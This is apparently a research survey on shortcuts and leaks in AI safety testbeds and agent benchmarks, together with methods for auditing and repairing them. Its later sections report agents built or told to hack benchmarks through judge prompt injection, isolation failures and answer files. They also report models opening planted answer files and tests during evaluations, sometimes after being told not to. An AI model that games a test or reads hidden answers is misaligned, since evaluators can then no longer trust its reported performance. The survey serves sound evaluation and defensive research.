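Random splits hide a leak when related items end up in both the training and test sets. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied this with datasets whose questions came from a few writers. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the examples. Adding each question's writer to the model's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%.

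"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" tested models on examples from writers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for five groups of minor writers. These drops could mean only that some people write harder questions, so a further experiment on the most productive writers moved 10% to 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the examples were simply hard, this should have made little difference, but accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely changed on MultiNLI, so difficulty probably explains most of the differences there.

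For a testbed, the group could be the scenario author, the template, the software environment or the model that generated the records. Domain holdout exposed the table of tool names in AgentDojo-Traj, but it only catches cues that vary between groups. In LinuxArena, Demirkiran and Ernstberger trained a classifier on command text from nine environments and tested it on the tenth, holding out each environment in turn. The AUC was at least 0.900 in all ten tests because the difference between attacks and honest work appeared across the whole collection.

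### When a baseline fails

A partial-input baseline that scores at chance doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues show this by adding code words to SNLI. Each premise gets A, C or E, and each hypothesis gets B, D or F. The pairs A+B, C+D and E+F mean entailment, while the other six pairs indicate the remaining two labels. Every code word occurs equally often with each label, so one code word alone doesn't help a model predict the label, but the two together determine it.

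The same thing could happen in a testbed. Suppose a lamp means danger on odd-numbered levels and safety on even-numbered ones, and each combination is equally common. Neither the lamp nor the level number alone carries any information about R*, but together they carry the full bit.

Feng and colleagues also found a subtler case in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items the first model had missed. One such item, labeled contradiction, paired the noun "camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". In similar training examples, children smile at cameras. The noun is arguably weak evidence rather than pure artifact, but relying on it isn't the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

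An auditor can test pairs of channels as well as single ones, but nobody can list every combination. A null result also depends on the model used. Brown and colleagues found that their language model and their simpler classifier flagged largely different questions. They treat a small gain as a lower bound on what a model could learn.

### When the agent's actions decide what it sees

Models tested on a fixed dataset all read the same text, but in a sequential task the agent's actions determine which cues it sees, so the same leak can look large or absent depending on which policy generated the episodes. In the vase example, suppose R* records only whether the vase broke. The lamp reveals this perfectly, but the amount of usable information it provides still varies with the policy.

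| Policy that generated the episodes | Vase broken | Usable information in the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the long route | 0% | 0 bits |
| Rarely takes the short route | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| Takes each route half the time | 50% | 1 bit |

An auditor who tests only records of careful behaviour would find no leak, so the records should come from several policies, including reckless ones and, if possible, the agent under test. All the steps of an episode should also go in either the training set or the test set, since neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

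How an agent is trained can also affect whether a test detects a leak. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested agents that follow written directions through photographs of real homes. They removed the pictures, the directions or both, but always left the agent's previous action and a signal of which moves were possible. The table gives success rates in unfamiliar homes after two kinds of training. In the first, the agent always moves along the expert's route, whatever it would have chosen. In the second, it follows its own choices.

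| What the agent receives | Trained on the expert's route | Trained on its own route |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and directions | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Directions only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Pictures only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

With the first kind of training, a blind agent does nearly as well as one with full vision, while the original study's simple baseline scored only 16.3%. Expert routes have regular patterns, such as rarely turning left immediately after turning right, which the agent can learn from its last action. With the second kind, blind agents fall well behind. An auditor who used only one kind of training would misjudge how much the pictures matter.

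An agent's own past actions can become a cue in this way. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes the general problem of imitators that respond to something other than the expert's real reasons. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common case, in which the misleading cue is the previous action. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a model can predict recorded driving well by repeating the last action. Once the model drives the car itself, it may stop at a red light and never start again. Testing it on more recorded driving wouldn't reveal this problem.

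Sequential tasks also often have more than one score, and a leak may affect only one of them. In EmbodiedQA, an agent must move through a simulated house to answer questions such as what colour the bathtub is. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) found that models given only the question mostly beat or came close to existing agents. Always guessing that the bathtub is grey, for example, would be right about half the time. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) compared scores for answering and navigation, and found that the blindfolded model answered most accurately but navigated no better than random.

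## How can an auditor show that an agent relies on a cue?

An agent relies on a cue if its decisions change when the cue changes and everything relevant to the task stays the same. A partial-input baseline can show that a cue predicts the right answer, but a model that receives the whole input may never use that cue. To show reliance, an auditor therefore needs to experiment on the agent as well as analyze the dataset.

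### Why a predictive cue can go unused

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) imagine a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. A person who sees only the giveaways has to use them, but one who sees the whole examples may learn to do the task properly.

They tested this on SNLI, where the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. They took 300 test items that simple models had got right and rewrote each premise so that the label changed. In one item, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, she rides it across the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer to both versions.

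RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data, got about 73% of the edited items right, while a simple model based on short word sequences got 16%. So RoBERTa was using the premise, even though its training data would have let it do fairly well without doing so. It scored only 42% on items whose label changed from neutral to entailment. It may have kept treating mentions of reasons and purposes, which are typical of neutral hypotheses, as a sign of neutrality.

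*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the exercise on more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result from one testbed holds for another.

### Three levels of evidence

Demirkiran and Ernstberger divide an audit of a guard into three levels. They split each benchmark record x into the suspected cue, z, and everything else needed to judge the action, s. The label is y, and the decision g(x) is 1 if the guard blocks the action and 0 if it doesn't.

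*Label predictability* is how well a crude rule r, which sees only the cue, predicts the labels:

S_pred(r) = M({(r(z_i), y_i)}),

where M is a metric such as AUC or balanced accuracy. The rules based on the tag and on tool names in AgentDojo-Traj belong here. They say nothing about any guard.

*Observational guard association* compares how often the guard blocks records with and without the cue:

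Δ_assoc = E[g(x) | cue present] − E[g(x) | cue absent].

The auditor can calculate this within a group of similar records, such as safe steps only.

*Paired decision sensitivity* requires an edit T that changes the cue and leaves s alone. If the guard always gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor can count the decisions that flip:

p_flip = (1/n) Σ 1[g(x_i) ≠ g(T(x_i))].

Many language models give varying answers to the same input, so for these the auditor needs the change in the probability of blocking, estimated from repeated calls:

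Δ_T = (1/n) Σ (Pr[g(T(x_i)) = 1] − Pr[g(x_i) = 1]).

The difference between the last two formulas matters in practice. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared single calls to GPT-5.6 Luna before and after an edit, 6% to 7% of the decisions differed. But decisions also differed at that rate between repeated calls on identical inputs, so an auditor who only counted flips would have attributed random variation to the edit.

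### What an association can't settle

Demirkiran and Ernstberger used association to choose a guard for their experiment. In AgentDojo-Traj, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of safe steps with the tag around outside text and 0.4% of safe steps without it, a gap of 74 points. The other six guards had gaps of about 4 to 10 points.

Tagged and untagged steps also differ in the user's request, earlier events, the arguments passed to the tool, and the risk of the action. A guard that used only this information could show a gap too, so Haiku's gap, though suspicious, doesn't prove that it relies on the tag.

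An auditor can narrow down which cues an agent relies on by comparing records that match more closely. In AgentHarm-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps that use the same tool with the same arguments, where each group includes both safe and unsafe cases. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.92 for the unsafe cases and 0.41 for the safe ones, and the safe cases didn't score higher in any group. TS-Guard's scores therefore can't depend only on the tool's name and arguments, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the surrounding context affects them.

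### Rewording the tag and renaming the tools

For the paired experiment, Demirkiran and Ernstberger selected 64 tagged steps, eight safe and eight unsafe from each of the benchmark's four domains. They fixed the selection before running any guard on the edited versions, so they couldn't pick steps that gave striking results. Each step had four edited versions:

- **Tag reworded:** the tag's name changes from "information" to "untrusted external content", and the text inside stays the same.
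- **Tools renamed:** a meaningless code replaces each tool's name, but its description and arguments stay.
- **Both edits together.**
- **Placebo:** only the spacing of the data format changes.

The placebo measures how much a guard reacts to an edit that should make no difference. Each guard judged every version three times, for 960 calls in total. Demirkiran and Ernstberger interleaved the versions so that a gradual change in the provider's service wouldn't look like the effect of an edit.

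The table shows how much the share of blocked calls changed, in percentage points, with 95% ranges where Demirkiran and Ernstberger report them. Luna's placebo figure is derived from their placebo-adjusted results.

| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Tag reworded | −8.33 (−15.05 to −2.49) | 0.00 (−3.13 to 3.17) |
| Tools renamed | +11.46 (2.69 to 20.59) | +1.04 (−2.08 to 4.41) |
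| Placebo | −1.56 (−6.78 to 2.78) | +1.04 |

After subtracting the placebo's effect, Haiku's two effects are −6.77 and +13.02 points. With both edits together, blocking fell by only 2.60 points, as expected if the two effects partly cancel out. Luna reacted no more to the new tool names than to the placebo.

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so its only mistakes were blocking safe steps. Its reported accuracy was 73% with the original text, 82% with the reworded tag and 62% with the renamed tools, which implies that it wrongly blocked about 53%, 36% and 76% of the safe calls respectively. A company comparing guards on this benchmark could reach a different decision depending on the names of the tag and the tools.

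These averages come from few steps. Rewording the tag lowered blocking on six steps and raised it on none, while renaming the tools raised blocking on nine and lowered it on two.

On safe steps alone, rewording the tag lowered Haiku's blocking by 16.7 points, far less than the 74-point gap. The rest of the gap could still come from the tag, because the edited steps still have one. A guard that blocked almost anything involving tagged text, whatever the tag's name, would have a large gap, but rewording the tag wouldn't change how often it blocked. Removing the tag would test this, but it would also remove the information that the text came from outside, which a guard should take into account.

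Luna had a 10-point gap but no detectable response to the rewording, so the size of a gap can at best justify running the experiment.

### Did the edit change only the cue?

A paired edit is evidence of reliance on a shortcut only if it leaves the correct decision unchanged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger intended their edits to meet this condition, but nobody checked blind whether they did. Srikanth and Rudinger did run a blind check, in which one of them edited the items and the other labelled them without seeing the old or new label. Their chance-corrected agreement on the SNLI items was 0.78.

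The tag edit needs this kind of check because the new name explicitly labels the text as untrusted. Haiku became more lenient after the edit, though such a label might be expected to make a guard stricter. The clearer name may have helped Haiku separate the outside text from the action it had to judge. If so, the change shows that its reasoning improved, not that it was relying on a shortcut.

Renaming the tools is even harder to interpret because it may be what Atrey and colleagues call a *fat-hand intervention*, an edit that unintentionally changes something else that matters. A tool's name helps explain what it does, so a cautious guard may be right to distrust a tool named with random characters. The random names also changed from step to step, which wouldn't happen in a real company's software.

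The 64 steps also aren't a random sample, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose Haiku because its gap was the largest, so the result may not extend to other steps or models. They treat the 95% ranges as exploratory and conclude that Haiku is sensitive to these exact edits, which seems right and is a narrower claim than saying that it relies on a spurious cue.

Unintended changes are a bigger problem when a language model writes the edits. *RATE* (2024) tests how a feature such as positive sentiment affects the score a reward model gives a text. To deal with unintended changes, it rewrites each text to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. If the first rewrite changed only the sentiment, the second should restore the original distribution of scores, so any remaining difference suggests that the rewriting changed something else. An auditor could test a guard the same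 way by having one model reword a record and then restore it.

### Agreement with a cue, and decisions that don't flip

When a leaked answer is correct, a model that follows it and a model that solves the problem give the same response. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) separates the two by asking each question ten times with a cue and ten times without it. Its cues for exam questions include a check mark beside one option and a hidden comment marking an option as correct. Each cue points to a randomly chosen option, so it is often wrong, which makes it easier to see whether the model is following it. The paper counts a cue as having an effect if the model chooses that option at least 50 percentage points more often with the cue, and as having no effect if the rate changes by at most 15 points. It excludes the cases in between.

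*UNMASK* (2026) makes a similar comparison for text classifiers. It finds features associated with a classifier's predictions, then removes each feature from a sample of texts and tests whether the predicted probability falls on average. A change in probability can reveal an influence too weak to change the final label.

Suppose the robot with the vase and the lamp attributes half of the penalty to the lamp. If an auditor disconnects the lamp, the robot's estimate for the short route rises from −4 to 1, but the robot still prefers the long route, which is worth 2. The auditor can detect the lamp's influence only in the estimates, or in a test where the detour is long enough that disconnecting the lamp changes the robot's choice.

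Demirkiran and Ernstberger saw something similar in a compressed copy of TS-Guard, which gives the same answer each time it is run on the same input. Rewording the tag flipped 3 of its 64 decisions but changed some part of its assessment on 7 steps. Auditors should therefore record a guard's scores as well as its verdicts, and include both close and clear-cut decisions in their tests.

### Hint pixels

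An auditor who doesn't know which cue to edit needs some way of finding candidates. For agents that work from images, a common tool is the *saliency map*, a heat map of the regions that most affect the agent's output. The occlusion maps that pointed to the Seaquest score are one kind. They adapt a method from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which blurs the image I around a point (i, j) to give I′ and measures

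S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².

Here π is the list of raw scores the network gives to the possible actions, and the double bars denote the size of the change across the whole list.

To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues planted a leak. They had an expert agent choose an action for each frame and encoded its choice as a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions, which the agents could do from the hints alone. They trained control agents the same way, but with random hint pixels.

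After 3 million frames, both kinds of agent played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games tested. The maps also helped 31 students with little experience of such agents. After watching videos of two Breakout agents, 35.5% of the students picked the control agent as the more robust one, and 58.1% did when the maps were added.

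The agents were indistinguishable because the hints were always present and correct. Scrambling the hints during play would have directly tested whether an agent relied on them, since one that did should start to play badly.

### Why a heat map isn't enough

Greydanus and colleagues knew where the leak was in the hint-pixel experiment, and they describe the result as showing that the maps can pick out regions already known to be important. An auditor usually doesn't know where the leak is.

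In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested how much this matters. In one experiment, they trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays and pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of young children. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they used a paired edit, adding the tag to other X-rays and checking whether the model's answer changed. They classed a model as reliant if the tag switched its answer to "young child" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for every planted cue.

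When the X-ray contained the tag, heat maps of the models that relied on it highlighted it. But maps of the normal models often highlighted it too, even though they didn't use it. The maps were also poor at detecting a less visible cue, a blurred background. In a separate study, 200 people used various explanations to decide whether to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Participants who hadn't heard about the possible cues never conclusively rejected the faulty model. Among those who had, only users of a method that tests for a named concept rejected it.

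Atrey and colleagues looked at how researchers use saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. For one of those 3, the researchers just collected more saliency maps. For the other two, they changed the game, for example by adding an extra pellet beside a route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had practised. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its route, which suggests that it had memorised the route.

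They then tested three plausible readings of heat maps by changing the state of the game itself, so that the new picture was one the game could have drawn:

| What the map seemed to show | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Breakout agent aims at a tunnel through the bricks | Move the bricks sideways, or mirror the scene | The highlighting on the tunnel weakened or strengthened with its position |
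| An Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Freeze, reset, randomise or count down the score | Play changed, but the highlighting hardly did |
| An Amidar agent watches enemies that come close | Move enemies nearer or further away | Almost no effect on the highlighting |

The score experiment is especially relevant to leaks. Highlighting on the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in an ordinary game, even when altering the score made the agent play worse. An auditor could therefore use a saliency map to identify the score as worth investigating, but not to determine which changes to it would do harm. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring an agent's behavior but poor for explaining it.

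A heat map also shows where an agent is sensitive but not what it does with the information. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle had sensible-looking maps. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found the problem by using a different kind of agent, which first lists the objects on the screen, then calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and finally chooses an action with a readable decision tree. Removing the distance between the paddles from this agent's input made it use the ball instead. This method is more informative than a heat map, but the agent has to be built that way from the start.

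More recent work combines maps with other evidence. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the highlighting for each object, track these totals through training, and compare them with the agent's behaviour when the game changes. They agree that maps alone can't establish that an agent uses the highlighted features.

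### A reward model that looked for an absence

Michaud and colleagues combined a saliency map with hand-made inputs in a simple gridworld called CoinFlipGoal. A goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when it covers the block. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of pictures showing the grid before and after each move. Computing the true reward requires both pictures, because the agent hides the goal when it covers it. But the saliency map showed that the model's output depended almost entirely on the picture after the move.

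They guessed that the model had learned a simpler rule, which was to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This rule is always right in CoinFlipGoal. To test the guess, they made pictures that the game would never produce.

| Hand-made input | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | Close to 0 |
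| Many goals | 1 | Below 0 |

The outputs confirmed that the model had learned to detect "no goal visible" instead of "goal reached". The effect was stronger than expected, since extra goals pushed the reward below zero.

The policy trained on this reward model still worked, including in a new grid with goals in both corners. In that grid, the model gave a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Both rewards were wrong, but reaching a goal still earned more, so the agent learned to reach one. Its true return was almost the same as that of an agent trained on the correct reward.

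Michaud and colleagues describe a case where the cue would no longer match the real goal. If the grid contained an object that deleted every goal when the agent touched it, the reward model would reward the agent for touching it, but the true return would be zero. An auditor who finds that a reward model relies on a cue therefore still has to test whether this matters, by training a policy on the model in an environment where the cue and the real goal don't coincide and then scoring the policy on R*.

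### What an auditor can say

The table shows what each kind of evidence would justify saying in an audit report.

| Evidence | Justified claim | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A crude rule using the cue predicts the labels | An agent could pass this test by using the cue | Whether any agent does |
| The agent's decisions go with the cue | The cue is worth testing on this agent | Whether something else explains the pattern |
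| A saliency map highlights the cue | The output may be sensitive to that region | What the agent does with it, and whether the map is a false alarm |
| Decisions change under a paired edit, beyond repeats and a placebo | The agent is sensitive to this edit on these cases | Whether the edit changed anything relevant |
| The same, with a blind check that the right decision stayed the same | The agent relies on the cue in these cases | How common this is elsewhere |
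| No change under a paired edit | Any average effect of this edit is probably small, within the stated range | Other edits, other cues, and effects too weak to flip a decision |

By this standard, the evidence on Haiku belongs in the fourth row. For Luna, the reworded tag could still raise or lower blocking by about 3 points (95% range), so Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't claim that it has no effect.

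## How should a testbed be audited and repaired before use?

Developers can't run a paired experiment for every cue and every future agent, so it makes sense to close as many shortcuts as possible before anyone uses a testbed. In 2026, several teams automated much of this work by having language models attack benchmarks, repair them and check them for defects.

### Attacking the benchmark

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks. It maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for flaws, and writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions that a model under test would have.

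BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%. BenchJack found 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. The table's last column relates these classes to the distinction between leakage and tampering.

| Flaw class | What is wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scoring program share an environment | Mostly tampering |
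| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Leakage |
| Remote code execution | The scoring program runs code that the agent controls | Tampering |
| Judge prompt injection | Text in the agent's output can sway a language-model judge | Tampering |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords earn credit | Weak scoring |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring checks something easier than the task | Weak scoring |
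| Trust in untrusted output | The scoring program accepts reports that the agent can influence | Tampering |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need | Either leakage or tampering |

Answers that the agent could reach were one of the main flaws in only two of the ten benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-Bench. Isolation failures and reliance on untrusted output were more common, so an auditor who looks only for leaks can miss easier ways to pass without solving the task. Wang and colleagues also offer designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, including some about trial attacks before release.

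A near-perfect score for BenchJack doesn't mean that other models' scores on these benchmarks are false. BenchJack has instructions to cheat and access to the scoring code, while a model in an ordinary test usually has neither.

### Why two papers count 323 and 409 exploitable tasks

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to find ways of passing computer-terminal tasks without solving them as intended. A language-model judge separated cheating from honest solutions. The tasks came from SETA, a large automatically generated collection, and from four smaller collections in the Terminal-Bench family.

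*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) are later papers with overlapping authors. Both report 3,632 successful attacks, but they give different numbers of exploitable tasks.

| Paper | Tasks attacked | Exploitable in SETA | Exploitable in the Terminal-Bench family | Total |
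|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 1,860 | 241 | 90 | 331 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 | 238 | 85 | 323 (16%) |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 | 238 | 171 | 409 (22%) |

The figure of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because some of the collections overlap. This explains little of the difference, since 323 out of 1,860 would still be only 17%. The rest comes from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count doubles. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rises from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The papers don't explain the change, which probably doesn't come from new attacks, since the number of attacks is the same. Until somebody publishes the reason, "between 17% and 22%" is the safest summary for the whole set, and neither figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 deserves much confidence.

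Both counts measure what models can do when told to cheat, so a task's presence on the list isn't evidence that any particular model cheated on it. Most of the attacks didn't involve leaks. In about 15% of them, the model read the scoring code or an answer key, while in 62% it submitted something that passed the tests but did no real work.

### Checking a repair

After a repair, the shortcut must fail and legitimate solutions must still pass. Blocking one known attack is fairly easy. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken, almost all the original attacks stopped working. But BenchJack found new attacks on the patched versions, and only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

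Wang and colleagues continued with four of the better-designed benchmarks. The others had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the scoring in the same process, which a patch can't fix. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of the four, and it found no exploitable tasks in WebArena or OSWorld, though some may remain.

Zhong and colleagues automate both halves of the check with three language-model agents. A *hacker* looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a *fixer* changes the scoring to block it, and a *solver* then attempts the task as intended. The change stays only if the solver passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

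They tried it on KernelBench, a benchmark that tests how well models write fast programs for graphics processors. Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the result. To save time, they replaced the solver with the benchmark's reference solution.

| Scoring code | Published exploits that work | The model's own attacks that work | Honest solutions that pass |
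|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the loop, with two defences relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The loop stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution. The fixer had blocked the standard way of submitting a custom program, which the reference solution did not use. Zhong and colleagues later found this and had the fixer relax the two defences responsible. An auditor who reported only the attack rate would have missed the problem and judged the first repair a complete success.

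The zeros also have narrower limits. All the attacks were on one task, though the other 99 use the same scoring code. An attack counted only if it faked a speedup of at least twelvefold. The model without hints made 49 attempts, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

On a more varied set of 77 terminal tasks, this time with a real solver, the success rate fell only from 50% to 39% for published exploits and from 39% to 17% for the stronger model's own attacks. Honest passes fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, where the agent had to debug a statistical program, the new checks compared its calculations with a reference and so rejected some legitimate improvements. In another, the agent has to erase a file securely. Changing the scoring can't repair this task, because a securely erased file and an ordinary deleted one look the same inside the test environment.

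Zeng and colleagues improved the method by first moving scoring to a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's expected output files. They also accepted a patch only after three checks: a review of whether it changes the task, a replay of known honest solutions, and a fresh attempt by a model that hasn't seen those solutions. The table shows results on 102 terminal tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the attacker and a weaker model doing the repairs.

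| State of the benchmark | Honest attempts that pass | Own attacks that work | Published exploits that work | Attacks that work when the scoring code is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Sandbox and full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Same, without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

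Without the three checks, the benchmark looks more secure but rejects many more honest attempts. Dropping the replay alone lowers the honest rate only to 87.6%, and dropping either of the others doesn't lower it, so the checks overlap. The fresh attempt can still catch what the replay misses. In one case, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a new one that needed an extra file.

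The last column shows that an attacker who can read the repaired scoring code still succeeds in 63% of attempts, so publishing that code removes much of the protection. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue of exploits could help attackers too, though they consider the risk low because they used only public models.

### Tasks that honest agents fail

Some unrepaired benchmarks reject honest work, and a broken task can make a safe agent look unsafe. Tu, Wang and colleagues built BenchGuard to find such defects (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026). It uses a language model to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment.

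An audit of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task's instructions named a different data file from the reference solution. Another task asked for chemical structures in a standard notation, but the script looked for drug names. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the issues experts had identified, for less than $15.

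A second system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses an agent to inspect each task's files. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system flagged major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Safety and alignment had the highest rate of the nine domains, at 42.2% of 3,900 tasks. About half of the issues in that domain concerned scoring.

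This figure is worrying, but it counts flags, not confirmed defects. On three benchmarks with lists of known issues, 41% to 58% of the system's findings exactly matched a listed issue. More of the findings may be real, because the lists are incomplete. However, none of the three is a safety benchmark. When both systems used the same model on the bioinformatics tasks, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of 24 known issues and BenchGuard found 13, a difference too small to favour either.

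Neither system is mainly a leak detector. A lamp that lights whenever a vase breaks is consistent with the instructions, the reference solution and the scoring, so a search for inconsistencies could easily miss it.

### Rules for building environments

Some faults are avoidable from the start. The developers of *Avalon-M1* audited their 147 training environments throughout a reinforcement-learning run, usually every few days, and merged 305 fixes. Their rules include the following:

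- Reference answers stay outside the agent's sandbox, and hidden tests enter it only for grading.
- Feedback reports only correctness, the score and counts.
- Trivial policies, such as always giving the same answer or doing nothing, score about zero.
- Network rules allow what a task needs and block the task's own solution.

Trivial policies can score well. In one environment, agents had to build a program that runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every test received 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Auditors can search for clusters of identical scores like this one without knowing what caused them.

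The developers fixed many of these cases with credit that corrects for chance. For tests with valid and invalid cases, one option is Youden's J:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1.

Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives no credit for accepting everything (1 + 0 − 1 = 0) or for flipping a coin (0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0). One cryptography environment had multiplied the shares instead, which gives no credit for a constant answer but gives a coin flip a quarter of the credit (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). In a simulation, guessing scored about eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation.

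The rule about feedback is too loose for a safety test. In a training environment, the agent is meant to receive the score, but if a test hides R*, any number calculated from R* is a leak, even a count. Gallego's grid experiments showed that a language model can find the safe route from a few warning counts. A safety testbed should return R and nothing derived from R*.

Closing one leak can lead agents to exploit another. After the developers of one set of coding tasks removed solutions from the version history, an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the code or the fix from the web. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The developers concluded that "every model-visible channel is a leak channel". They also warn that some of their defences blocked honest programs, and recommend measuring this in real runs.

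### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Testers can also plant a shortcut and measure how often agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this in Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of 21 text games that includes Wordle and Battleship. While playing, the agent can browse a small simulated file system. The software automatically records when the agent opens a file that contains the answer, so nobody has to interpret the transcript.

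Twelve models played each game in five series of three. The table shows the share of series in which a model used the planted shortcut.

| Planted shortcut | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| File with the answer | 12.7% | 0% to 56% |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| Readable copy of the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| File that changes what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% to 31% |

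The answer file and the opponent's readable instructions are leaks, while the file that affects the opponent allows tampering. How often a model uses one kind of shortcut is a poor guide to how often it uses the others. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series but opened the answer file in only 10%. Models generally cheated more in harder games, and forbidding cheating reduced the rate, but not to zero.

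The default prompts didn't say whether the files were off limits. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, but they point out that models that cheated once in a series of Wordle games almost always cheated again.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic terminal tasks. They put the reference solution and the hidden tests in a folder called "admin" and varied how much they told the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs without a warning, in 15.9% after a general warning about shortcuts, and in none after an instruction to avoid files with solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% without a warning to 59.8% with the general warning, and was still 16.3% after an instruction not to read that folder.

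These rates are a lower bound on cheating, because the software monitors only the planted files. But some of the behaviour it records is fairly innocent. According to the paper, a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the printed text of the note only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had, and offered to redo the work without them. This counts as a hack, though it is much less worrying than reading the tests secretly.

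Some capable models would probably recognise the plant, since a labelled folder of answers is unusual in a real project and models can often tell tests from real use. The published reasoning doesn't settle whether they do. After the general warning, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in one run that it would avoid "leaked labels", which could reflect good habits or a guess about what the test was about. A low rate of using the plant is therefore hard to interpret, but a high rate is more informative because it shows that models used the plant whether or not they recognised it.

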